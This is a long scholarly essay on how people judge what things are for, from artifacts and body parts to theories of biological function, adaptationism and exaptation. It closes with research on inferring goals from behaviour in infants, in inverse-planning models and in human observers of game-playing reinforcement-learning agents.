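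Experiment 4 was meant to separate success from fit, with 800 participants and more complicated artifacts. In one story, five chemicals accidentally get into a batch of charcoal crayons. Some people preparing a fireworks display need to "pyrronify" their materials, which requires something that turns bright yellow when it burns. In the high-fit version, the five chemicals are the ones usually involved in this colour change. In the low-fit version, they are chemicals that crayons normally need. The crayons then either burn bright yellow or fail to. Participants rated how far they agreed that the crayons were for pyrronifying.

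Agreement averaged 3.19 when the artifacts succeeded and 1.46 when they failed. Fit made no significant difference (p = 0.10), and Joo and colleagues conclude that it does not affect judgments about what things are for.

Adding the chemicals probably didn't vary fit in Liquin and Lombrozo's sense. Readers can judge for themselves how well thick fur suits keeping warm, but with five unnamed chemicals and an invented process they have to rely on what the story tells them. They are more like the participants who read about dorastic mintels, whose ratings of fit showed no sign of a shared impression. Joo and colleagues don't report asking anyone how well the crayons suited pyrronifying, so they can't show that the high-fit crayons seemed more suitable.

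The success condition may also have made the crayons seem more suitable, so part of the effect of success could be an effect of fit. Pyrronifying requires something that burns bright yellow, whatever chemicals produce the color, and participants who learned that the crayons burned this way had good reason to think them suited to the job.

A p-value of 0.10 also does not show that there was no effect. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the difference between the two fit conditions at about a quarter of a point. The data are compatible with any difference from zero to nearly 0.6 points, which would be a third of the effect of success.

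Finally, all participants in Experiment 4 knew whether the crayons worked. Outside an experiment, people often have to guess from a thing's form whether it would do a job. Fit could therefore influence what they think a thing is for by making them expect it to work. Experiment 4 couldn't detect this influence, but it does give some evidence that having the right ingredients adds little once people know that a thing works.

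### Cars are for driving

Korman and Khemlani studied general statements of purpose, which they call teleological generics. People park their cars as often as they drive them, but "cars are for driving" sounds true and "cars are for parking" sounds false. Korman and Khemlani propose that people see driving as part of what it is to be a car. If so, people should also agree that cars, by virtue of being cars, are for driving, and that a car that isn't for driving is abnormal.

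They tested this with 22 familiar artifacts and body parts, pairing each with its main function and with another activity. On a scale from −3 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true), acceptance averaged 2.50 for the main functions and −0.67 for the other activities. Answers to the further statements, about what is normal or what a thing is supposed to be for, followed the same pattern.

Korman and Khemlani also asked a separate group of 51 people how good a fit each thing had with each function. These are some of the results:

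| Statement | Average fit (1 to 7) | Average acceptance (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars are for driving | 6.31 | 2.60 |
| Noses are for sniffing | 6.00 | 1.60 |
| Eyes are for blinking | 5.76 | 0.32 |
| Shoes are for wearing | 5.62 | 2.36 |
| Knives are for sharpening | 5.27 | −0.84 |
| Cars are for painting | 2.23 | −2.16 |

Fit alone doesn't determine what people think a thing is for. Eyes got a slightly higher fit rating for blinking than shoes did for wearing, but people were much more confident that shoes are for wearing than that eyes are for blinking. Still, they were close to neutral about blinking, which makes it a weaker counterexample than Korman and Khemlani suggest.

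Across all 44 statements, the published averages for fit and acceptance have a correlation of about 0.91. Among the 22 statements about other activities, such as sniffing and painting, the correlation is still about 0.87, so the relationship doesn't arise only because main functions fit better than silly alternatives.

In Korman and Khemlani's first statistical model, which predicted acceptance from fit and four other ratings, fit was a significant predictor (β = 0.59, p = 0.007). It stopped being significant (β = 0.06, p = 0.59) when they added people's acceptance of statements such as "eyes, by virtue of being eyes, are for seeing". They take this as evidence that people rely on the connection between a kind of thing and its function, and not on fit. But the longer statement contains the claim whose acceptance the model was predicting, that eyes are for seeing, and acceptance of the two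 correlated at 0.99. Anything that persuades people of the shorter claim should also persuade them of the longer one. Adding acceptance of the longer statement to the model would therefore hide the influence of fit even if fit were the reason people accepted both.

The same model included what Korman and Khemlani call causal history, which they measured by asking, for example, whether driving is a consequence of cars. This tests only the first of Wright's two conditions, and even the throbbing of a heart meets that one. To test the second, they would have had to ask whether cars exist because people wanted to drive. They also say that people reject the idea that driving is a consequence of cars, although agreement with it averaged 1.70 on the scale from −3 to 3.

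Different people rated fit and purpose, so nobody rated a statement's fit right after accepting it. But the people who rated fit may have been influenced by already knowing what cars are for. They may also have rated how well cars perform, since nobody asked them about success separately. If so, the results are easier to reconcile with Experiment 4. Perhaps fit matters to purpose attributions mainly because things with a suitable form usually work.

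### Beyond artifacts

Joo and colleagues suggested looking at cases where nobody intended the original function. A heron's wings, for example, evolved for flying but also help it fish. In *From Artifacts to Human Lives* (2025), Prinzing, Rose and colleagues asked about the purposes of six kinds of thing, including animals and body parts. Their three studies had 3,430 participants.

In the first study, participants read four stories about one kind of thing. In a story about an institution, two siblings start the Jolly Candy company, either to sell lollipops called rocket pops or to sell other things. Later they decide either to sell only rocket pops or to stop selling them. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the purpose of the company is to sell rocket pops. In the second study, every thing had a current use it wasn't designed for, and the researchers varied how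 well it served that use. The table shows how many points each factor added to agreement.

| Kind of thing | Original design | Present use | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 2.48 | 2.33 | 0.74 |
| Institutions | 2.03 | 3.12 | 1.13 |
| Human lives | 1.87 | 2.42 | 1.27 |
| Sacred objects | 3.20 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| Animals | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.21 |
| Body parts | 2.09 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

All three factors mattered for every kind of thing. The effect of effectiveness averaged about one point, and follow-up data suggested that it varied mostly because some stories conveyed effectiveness better than others. Whether the use was morally good made very little difference. People were about as willing to say that a company's purpose was to sell rocket pops when the lollipops contained an addictive substance as when they contained a nutritious one.

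Causal history also matters when people judge what a thing is for, since that history includes its original design. Present use counts even for body parts, though less than original function does.

How much design and use each matter also depends on who designs the thing and who uses it. In the third study, Prinzing and colleagues swapped these roles. When the siblings founded their company and hired managers later ran it, original design added 2.99 points and present use added 1.34. When a hired firm founded the company for them and the siblings later took control, original design added 0.93 points and present use added 3.52. People seem to have cared most about what the owners wanted, whether the owners were founding the company or running it. For sacred objects, people gave similar weight to the aims of gods.

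Prinzing and colleagues suggest that people treat some parties as having authority over a thing's purpose. This can't fully explain the results, because swapping the roles made little difference for artifacts or human lives. For artifacts, original design also had a clearly larger effect than present use in this study, whereas the two effects were almost equal in the first. Their relative sizes evidently depend on the stories and aren't fixed.

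An average can also hide disagreement. In stories where people used a sacred object in a way its divine maker had not intended, participants' average agreement that this use was its purpose fell in the middle of the scale, but most participants either clearly agreed or clearly disagreed. Joo and colleagues found similar splits. "Purpose" may have two senses, one tied to original intentions and the other to current practice. But participants don't seem to divide into groups that each stick to one sense, because Prinzing and colleagues compared each person's answers across stories and found no such groups. People may switch between the senses, or they may be unsure whose intentions count.

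### Children, designers and users

Developmental psychologists have long asked when children start to care about what an object's designer intended. According to Kelemen and Carey (2007), adults take a "design stance", treating an artifact's intended function as its essence. On this view, the intended function determines the artifact's kind, its visible properties and the uses it can serve.

Adults often classify things by what they were designed for. Rose and Schaffer (2017), in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips in which adults learned about an object that looked like a lampshade but was designed to keep off the rain. They judged that it was an umbrella. Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked about an object made for making tea but now used for watering flowers. Adults relied on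 the original function and called it a teapot. Matan and Carey also reported that younger children did not yet give design the same priority, and that this changed between the ages of four and six.

What a thing is and what it is for are separate questions. In an example from Fong (2024), an old mug that holds pencils is still a mug, though its owner might well say it is for pencils. German and Johnson (2002) found that five-year-olds also answer the two questions differently. When the children judged an object's function, they had no preference between what it was made for and what its owner used it for, but they preferred the designer's name for it to the owner's.

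People may be more likely to accept a new use as an object's purpose when many people use the object that way. In a 2007 study, Siegel and Callanan described an object that somebody had made for trapping bugs but many people now used for collecting raindrops. Adults and children as young as five tended to say it was for collecting raindrops.

Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, got a different result from adults. They showed people drawings of unfamiliar objects. In one example, Jack made the object for catching goldfish, but either Sally or everyone now uses it for carrying bottles. One group was asked whether it was really for carrying bottles or catching fish, and another whether it was really a bottle carrier or a fish catcher. Each person judged four objects, so someone answering at random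 would choose the answer that matched the design twice on average.

| Average number of choices based on design, out of 4 | What is it for? One user | What is it for? Everyone | What is it? One user | What is it? Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Adults relied on design throughout, even when everyone used the object for something else. Children showed no reliable preference between design and use when judging what an object was for. When deciding what an object was, they relied on design, but only if a single person used it differently.

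The adults' answers seem to conflict with those in Joo and colleagues' first experiment and in Siegel and Callanan's study. Differences between the stories may partly explain this. In Joo and colleagues' story, the townspeople had agreed to give up the original use, whereas Defeyter and colleagues said only that everyone used the object in another way. Defeyter and colleagues' question may also have mattered. Asking what something is *really* for could make people think of the designer, and having to choose one purpose prevents them from saying that the object is for both.

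The children were indifferent between designer and user, but they may still have considered the objects' form. Defeyter and colleagues chose objects for which at least 85% of a separate group of adults had found both functions equally plausible, so form gave the children no reason to choose one over the other. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007), in *The Role of Information in Representing Artificial Kinds*, argue that people combine knowledge of mechanics with knowledge of the goals of those who make and use things. A thing's mechanics can rule out some functions, and these goals can help people choose among the rest.

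Asher and Kemler Nelson found more direct evidence that young children care about form in *Was It Designed To Do That?* (2007). They encouraged three- and four-year-olds to ask about unfamiliar artifacts. Some children were told a function that plausibly explained the object's structure. Others were told one that the object could perform but that left most of its structure unexplained. The second group were less satisfied and kept asking what the object was for. They knew the object could do what they had been told, but they still cared whether that function fit its structure, in the way that holding a door open does not fit the structure of a dictionary.

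Asher and Kemler Nelson think the children were asking themselves what a designer could have intended. Defeyter and colleagues reply that the children only needed to expect a connection between structure and function. The evidence and shortcut readings of adults' judgments disagree in much the same way.

### Purposes as answers to "why"

People can say what a thing is for without explaining it, but they very often cite purposes when asked for an explanation. In *Explanation by essence*, Rose and Nichols asked 150 adults which features make a bee a bee, for example, and what explains why it has them. For animals and artifacts alike, 79% of the answers cited only a purpose. At most 1% cited only an underlying cause such as DNA.

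The participants weren't simply ignorant of genetics. In a second experiment, 62% of explanations for differences between siblings, such as why some heron chicks have larger beaks than others in the same brood, cited only a cause. For differences between species, such as why herons have larger beaks than robins, 79% of explanations cited only a purpose.

Rose and Nichols conclude that people use purposes to make sense of features without thinking of them as direct causes. A large beak makes sense for a bird that eats fish, just as tines make sense on a fork. This resembles a judgment of fit. But the researchers counted an answer as citing a purpose if it said that a feature served a goal such as survival. Someone who gives that answer may be thinking of natural selection, so the answers can't show whether people had a causal history in mind.

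In a third experiment, people explained the features of randomly chosen kinds of thing. They cited a purpose alone in 67% of answers about animals but in 5% of answers about non-living natural things such as rivers and soil. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants accepted about half of the unwarranted explanations they read, many of which were about non-living things. The questions differed, but people may find it much easier to accept a purpose for a river than to think of one themselves.

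## When good fit justifies a functional explanation

Whether people are right to accept a purpose for a heart but not for a river depends partly on what a function is. Philosophers have two main theories. On the historical theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind exist. On the causal-role theory, its function is what it contributes to how a larger system works, regardless of how it got there.

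### The historical theory

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition that runs roughly as follows. A thing has the function F if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that performed F, partly because of the properties it has copied, and it exists because they performed F.
2. It is the product of something that itself had the function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing things of this sort.

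Hearts meet the first condition, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts. The second condition covers new inventions such as the first pair of spectacles. Millikan thinks intentions have functions too, so the spectacles could get their function from their maker's intention.

In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defends a narrower theory that applies only to biology. In her definition, which Buller quotes, a part's function is whatever effect of parts of that type made the animal's ancestors fitter and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

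Things that don't work provide the best case for the historical theory. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why it counts as diseased. Neither its present abilities nor its resemblance to healthy hearts can explain this. Millikan points out that driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. But a can opener of a completely new design is still a can opener even if it has never opened a can.

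The hard case is an accidental duplicate. Suppose that randomly moving molecules happen to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps as well as the original's, but it isn't a copy of earlier hearts and nobody made it. By Millikan's definition it has no function, and the double's eyes are not for seeing. Many people find this absurd. Millikan accepts it, and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has fooled many people who knew what "gold" meant.

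Millikan's reason is that the present properties that lead people to see a purpose in a thing are only a mark of its function. Similarly, turning litmus paper red is a mark of acid, but it isn't what makes something an acid. She thinks the mark of function is infallible in the actual world, because nothing nearly as complex as an animal has ever come together by accident. She may be right about whether an organ has some function, but it doesn't follow that an organ has every function it suits. For example, noses are well suited to holding up spectacles, but that isn't their function.

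### The causal-role theory

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that scientists use functions to explain how a system manages to do something, not why its parts are there. An assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker can do a simple job and the jobs are done in the right order. A worker may be able to do many things, but only the job that figures in this explanation is the worker's function on the line.

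In Cummins's definition, a part has the function F in a system, relative to an explanation of something the system can do, if and only if

- the part is capable of F in that system, and
- the explanation is a good one and relies partly on the part's capacity for F.

A heart therefore has the function of pumping relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. The accidental double is no problem for this theory, since its heart does the same job as anyone else's. Harvey's ignorance of natural selection is no problem either. Cummins adds the case of pigeons that no longer benefit from flying, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no predators. Biologists would still say that the function of their wings is to enable them to fly.

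The heart's noise is a harder case. The circulatory system makes a throbbing sound, and the heartbeat explains the throb, so the heart seems to have the function of making a noise. Cummins replies that talk of functions makes sense only to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that the way the parts are organised explains much of what the system does. The heart's noise hardly qualifies, because it is too similar to the noise it is meant to explain. He admits that this is a matter of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives another awkward example, a piece of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve.

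The diseased heart is a more serious problem, because Cummins requires a part to be capable of performing its function. One could say that the heart belongs to a type whose members normally pump, but Millikan would ask why a heart that can't pump belongs to that type.

| Case | Historical theory | Causal-role theory |
|---|---|---|
| The accidental double's heart | Has no function | Has the function of pumping |
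| A heart too diseased to pump | Has the function of pumping | Lacks the function of pumping |
| The heart's noise | Is not a function | Is a function only relative to a rather trivial explanation |

On the causal-role theory, good fit is fairly direct evidence of function, because something with a form suited to pumping can probably pump. But such a function doesn't explain why the thing exists. Cummins imagines a block of stone that fell from an ancient building and stuck upright in a mosaic of the zodiac. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Its function is now to tell the time, but that function doesn't explain why the stone is there.

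Cummins thinks the same is true of hearts. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and an animal has a heart because it inherited genes for one. Natural selection can remove a bad set of genes but can't rewrite it. This argument holds for any single mutation, but the historical theory requires only that today's animals have hearts, and not something else, because animals with hearts left more descendants. Selection also affects which improvements are possible later, since a mutation can improve an organ only in animals that already have it.

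Both theories can therefore be useful, provided people don't use one kind of function to answer the other kind of question. *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* takes this view, and concludes that a feature exists in order to do something only if selection favoured it for doing that. Good fit can therefore justify a teleological explanation only as evidence of that history of selection.

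### From fit to a designer

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts suit the job of keeping time so exactly that it would not work if they had a different shape or size. Paley concluded that somebody must have made it, and that even someone who had never seen a watch being made could tell. He then made the same argument about living things. For example, a fish's lens is rounder than a land animal's, as the laws of optics require for an eye that works under water.

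David Hume had already answered arguments of this kind in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779. Philo, the sceptic in the dialogue, says that people infer a builder from a house because they have experience of builders, but they have no experience of anybody making animals, which come from other animals. He also says that an animal with badly matched parts could not survive, so the animals people see must have well-matched ones. He adds that a beautiful ship doesn't prove its carpenter was a genius, because he may be copying a design that others improved over centuries by trial and error.

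Hume couldn't explain how trial and error could work without a maker. Paley was right that an eye is very unlikely to be a lucky accident and that its usefulness for seeing helps explain why it exists. But he wrongly thought that only a designer could make something exist because it is useful. Natural selection is also a consequence etiology, a causal history in which a thing exists because of what it does, and we can't tell from good fit alone whether selection or design produced it.

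Evidence other than good fit can distinguish natural selection from design. Kant observed, in a passage that De Smedt and De Cruz quote, that one watch does not produce other watches. Living things do reproduce, as natural selection requires, although Paley thought that a watch that copied itself would be even better evidence of a designer. Living things also have many useless and faulty features, which count against a designer but are expected from a process that can only modify what is already there.

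### From fit to the function of a fossil

Palaeontologists can't watch extinct animals use their bodies, so they have to infer function from form. In *Functional Morphology in Paleobiology*, Rudwick (2017) describes a method he developed in the 1950s and 1960s while studying brachiopods, sea animals with two hinged shells that they open to filter food from the water. For each function a structure might have had, he worked out a "paradigm", the form that would perform that function as efficiently as the animal's materials allowed. He then compared each paradigm with the fossil.

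Some fossil brachiopods have valves with zigzag edges. In 1937 the palaeontologist Herta Schmidt suggested that the zigzag protected the animal by giving the open shell a long, narrow slit instead of a wide gap, which would keep out large particles. Rudwick calculated what shape would give a slit of the same width all the way round. The sides of the zigzags would have to curve in a particular way, and the zigzags would have to shrink towards the hinge, where the valves move apart less. Many of the fossils came very close to this shape. In a few animals that had injured the edge of their shell, the edge had grown back into the form that gave the right protection at that point. A zigzag edge doesn't always produce a corrugated surface, which counts against an older idea that zigzags strengthened the shell by corrugating it.

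For Rudwick, a good match shows only that a structure could have performed a function efficiently. To conclude that it did, he relied on an analogy with living animals and, where he could, showed that the structure would have been bad at anything else. A poor match proves even less, because the investigator may not have thought of the right function.

Rudwick also maintained that his method did not depend on any theory of how the structures had originated. If so, its immediate conclusion is about a function in Cummins's sense, and the claim that zigzags exist because they kept particles out also needs support from evolutionary biology. Rudwick found some. Zigzags appear in so many separate groups of brachiopods that they almost certainly evolved many times, and luck is a poor explanation for the same precise shape recurring so often. Plotnick and Baumiller (2000), in *Invention by evolution*,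 report that biomechanics has since replaced the paradigm method, but they agree that claims about the functions of fossils can be robust and testable.

### The dispute over adaptationism

Stephen Jay Gould was at first enthusiastic about Rudwick's method but later turned against this way of thinking. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accuse evolutionary biologists of dividing an animal into separate traits and inventing a useful purpose for each. They argue that when a trait seems to do its job badly, biologists call it a compromise with another useful trait, so even poor fit counts as evidence of adaptation. They also object that biologists accept such stories merely because they are plausible.

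The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up its dome. Gould and Lewontin say that these spaces are left over when a dome rests on round arches, even though each contains a mosaic that suits its awkward shape so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the space for it. Some animal traits may likewise be by-products of how bodies grow, and others may have spread by chance.

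A plausible fit isn't enough to justify a functional explanation, because it can arise by luck. Suppose a trait has a 5% chance of suiting any given function by luck. A biologist who considers twenty unrelated functions then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of finding at least one good match, even if the trait has no function.

*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms (1985)* defends the biologists by arguing that their supposed faults are essential to research guided by any theory in which something is maximised or minimised. When a prediction fails, such researchers look for a constraint they have overlooked before they give up the theory. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that biologists should first look for a function because they can hardly prove that a trait is due to chance, and that this habit had led to most of what they knew about physiology. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed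 the spandrels example, arguing that the builders could have filled those corners in other ways and chose surfaces that would display mosaics well.

Mayr's argument is a good reason to look for functions, but not to accept the first one that seems to fit. Gould and Lewontin's objection to accepting explanations just because they are plausible still applies.

### Good fit with the wrong history

In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a trait that is now useful but that natural selection did not shape for its current use. The trait may have evolved for something else or begun as a by-product.

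One example comes from Darwin. The bones of a baby's skull are not yet fused, so the head can change shape as it passes through the birth canal. The gaps between the bones suit this purpose extremely well, and birth might be impossible without them. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have the same gaps. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them. Studying a human skull more closely would only have strengthened the mistaken impression that the gaps arose to ease birth. Darwin avoided this mistake by looking at animals that have the gaps but don't use them for that purpose.

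Whether an exaptation has the wrong history can depend on what is being explained. Feathers probably evolved before birds could fly, perhaps for warmth, so flight doesn't explain why feathers first evolved. But it helps explain why birds still have them and why many wing feathers are shaped as they are. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that a trait's function is whatever has recently led selection to maintain it. On his version of the historical theory, flight is a function of feathers even if they did not originate for it.

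### What the frog's snapping is for

Even a complete causal history can fail to determine what a trait is for. A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and it will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Where frogs evolved, nearly all small, dark, moving things were insects they could eat. When selection favoured snapping, the frog was catching something that was both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if snapping is for catching flies, but has succeeded if it is for catching small, dark, moving things.

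A frog's tongue can be described as being for catching flies or for catching small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one description over the other, because both are true of every catch that helped frogs survive and reproduce. The fit between structure and function doesn't decide between them either, since a quick tongue suits both jobs.

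Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* suggests an answer. He describes a toy containing balls of several sizes, of which only the smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls fall through the holes to the bottom. There is selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because size, not colour, determines which balls fall through. Similarly, a frog survives because what it swallows is nourishing, not because it is dark. Millikan reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the rest of the frog needed from a successful snap, which was food. This is part of her larger project of explaining what mental states represent by their biological role, which Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) introduce in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*.

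Neander disagreed about the frog's visual system. Size, darkness and movement did make a difference, because they triggered the snap. When a frog snaps at a pellet, a biologist studying its vision would say that its eyes are working normally. She concluded that the system's function is to detect small, dark, moving things. Dennett answered that there may be no fact about which description is right.

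Millikan and Neander's answers are easier to reconcile if Millikan's applies to whatever in the frog uses the catch and Neander's applies to the detector. The choice between the answers makes little difference to explaining why frogs snap, because on either one the habit spread because it fed them. The choice matters more in a place full of pellets, where the frog's history doesn't determine whether more snapping would be better.

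### When fit is strong evidence

By Bayes' rule, good fit strongly supports a functional explanation only if that fit would be unlikely if the explanation were false. A stone can make an excellent paperweight, but so can almost anything heavy, so its fit is no reason to think that somebody made it to hold down paper. The brachiopods' zigzags are much better evidence because few shapes would have given an even slit. Fit is also better evidence when people choose the function before examining the structure closely, since someone who can keep changing the function will probably find one that fits.

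A feature can fit a use precisely even if it was adopted for that use only later. Noses support spectacles well, for example, but they existed long before spectacles. Besides finding out whether the feature or the use came first, it can help to look for cases where the feature occurs without the use. Darwin noted that the sutures in young mammals' skulls help them through birth, but that young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have sutures too.

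There must also be some process by which a thing's effect could have influenced the thing itself. Someone who sees an aye-aye for the first time knows that it is an animal, and so has good reason to think that selection shaped its peculiar finger. They can then reasonably treat fit as evidence of what the finger is for, at least until better evidence comes along. The ozone layer is very well suited to protecting life, but planets don't reproduce, and no known process gives ozone layers to the planets whose inhabitants need them. The ozone layer and life on land suit each other because that life evolved under the layer's protection.

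Independent evidence about the process can support an explanation that doesn't seem to fit at all. In 2014 the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues compared zebras with other members of the horse family and found that stripes were associated with places where biting flies are common. Someone judging only by looks would probably have chosen camouflage, because the stripes seem suited to hiding in long grass or confusing a lion, but Caro's team found no consistent support for it. According to Garson, the leading theory is now that stripes deter flies, although nobody fully understands why flies avoid landing on them.

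## How people infer a goal from behaviour, and whether they do so with AI

Someone who sees a woman running towards a bus stop will probably think that she wants to catch the bus. They infer this from what she is doing and where, not from her physical form. Behaviour-goal fit is how well an agent's observed actions serve a supposed goal in its circumstances.

People can often judge structure-function fit from the form alone. An aye-aye's finger, for example, suits pulling out grubs even while the animal is asleep. But to judge behaviour-goal fit, an observer has to know something about the situation and about what else the agent could have done. Running suits catching a bus only if there is a bus to catch and walking would be too slow.

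A goal is also a much more recent cause than most functions. The aye-aye's finger evolved over generations, whereas the woman formed her intention a moment before she started running. Inferring her goal therefore means inferring part of the causal history of her action. An AI system's behaviour also has a training history, meaning the data, rewards and procedure that produced it. If observers knew this history, they could use it to work out the system's goal.

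### Infants expect efficient action

Babies can connect an action with a goal before they can talk. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues reported an experiment with one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Csibra describes it, along with later work on nine-month-olds, in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). The one-year-olds repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle. In one test film the ball still jumped, and in the other it went straight across.

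Infants of both ages looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign that they found it unexpected. They can't have been responding to novelty, because they had already seen the jump many times. In a control experiment, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the beginning, so jumping never helped the ball get anywhere. These infants had no reason to see the jump as a means to an end, and they didn't look longer at it afterwards.

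In the 2025 study *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 one-year-olds similarly looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour to an object than when it went directly. The data were over 300 times as likely if infants look longer at the detour as if they don't. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of six to eight months even looked longer at a hand that needlessly moved things out of its way than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

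Infants can infer a goal without seeing it achieved. In another of Csibra's animations, a big ball follows a small one. The small ball goes through a narrow gap, and the big one goes around the barriers and keeps following. One-year-olds later looked longer when the gap was wide enough for the big ball but it still took the detour. They seem to have inferred that the big ball was chasing the small one, although it never caught it.

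Csibra calls this way of seeing actions the teleological stance. It relates a movement, its surroundings and an end state without requiring any idea of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". Only the second mentions a mental state. If adults can also take the teleological stance, they can attribute a goal to an AI system without believing that it wants anything.

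The infants also knew nothing about where the balls had come from. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants who don't know which object an agent likes best still expect it to keep pursuing the same object when new ones appear, provided its earlier approach was efficient. So efficient action can be enough for an infant to attribute a goal. This doesn't show that older people, who know more, ignore an agent's past.

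### Planning in reverse

A person who knows someone's goal can often predict what they will do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals by running this prediction backwards. In their model,

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures behaviour-goal fit, which is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had the goal. The second term, the prior, is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions.

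To calculate the first term, the model assumes that agents usually, but not always, take the shortest route. Each step has a length of 1, or √2 if it is diagonal. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × length), where length is the distance covered by that action and the rest of the route, and β is how reliably the agent chooses shorter routes. If β is 2, an agent is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose a move as one that would make its route longer by 1. If β is 0.5, it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

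Baker and colleagues tested the model by showing 16 people dots moving through simple mazes and telling them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places. Place A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right, behind a wall that rose from the bottom edge. When the wall was solid, an alien going over the top could have been heading for either A or B, and people rated them about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that led more directly to B, people who saw an alien go over the top rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The alien's path was the same in both cases, so people's judgments changed because it hadn't taken the shortcut.

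The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97, but a much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, achieved 0.96. The model and the rule differ mainly when the latest moves are ambiguous, and in those cases people did take the earlier part of the path into account, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, 16 people judged what an alien had been aiming for at an earlier point on its path. Correlations with their judgements were 0.95 for the model, 0.91 for the simple rule and 0.57 for a version of the model in which goals never change.

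### Where an agent's history enters

Knowledge of an agent's history belongs mainly in the prior. Suppose a robot leaves a room, heading for either a loading door or its charger. In this invented example, the probability that it turns left is 0.6 if its goal is the door and 0.1 if its goal is the charger. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely, and sees the robot turn left, should give the door a probability of (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

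Suppose the observer has learned that engineers trained the robot by rewarding it for reaching the charger, and so gives a prior probability of only 0.1 that its goal is the door. After the same left turn, that probability becomes (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4. If the robot makes a second trip and turns left again, the probability rises to 0.8, assuming the robot has the same goal on both trips and its choices are otherwise independent. A known history therefore matters most when the observer has seen little behaviour, or when the behaviour would serve several goals equally well.

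History can also affect how people interpret the actions themselves. An observer who knows that a robot has had little training may see a detour as a mistake rather than evidence of another goal. Baker and colleagues' second experiment is weak evidence of this. They told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the best value of β fell from 2 to 0.5, as if people expected much less reliable agents. But participants also had to judge an earlier moment, which is harder and may be the real reason for the change.

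These experiments can't show whether people use an agent's history, because participants read nothing about how the aliens got their goals. Participants also learned at the start that each alien had a goal and what the possible goals were, which observers of an AI system may not know.

### Watching trained agents

People find it fairly hard to tell what goal a trained agent is pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. They rewarded one agent for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people were then told the four possible goals and asked which one an agent was pursuing. Each person answered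 four questions for each of four kinds of evidence. With four goals to choose from, guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing from a similar position | 53.0% |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

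Video was clearly the most useful, as we would expect if people judge goals by how a series of actions fits a situation. Yet people who watched it got nearly half of the answers wrong, partly because the same actions can serve more than one goal. An agent that eats dots will also eat energy pills on the way, and people watching the dot-eating agent chose pills and ghosts about as often as the right answer. People were also often too confident, and when they had only a description of the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate.

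Those next-action answers may also reveal people's priors. All four goals were equally common, but people chose survival 144 times out of 400 and losing a life only 86 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to think agents are doing something sensible. This would fit Baker and colleagues' model, since a single action is weak evidence and people's answers would therefore depend mostly on their priors. But a preference for sensible goals can't fully explain the answers, because people chose pills and ghosts, which is also a sensible goal, only 59 times.

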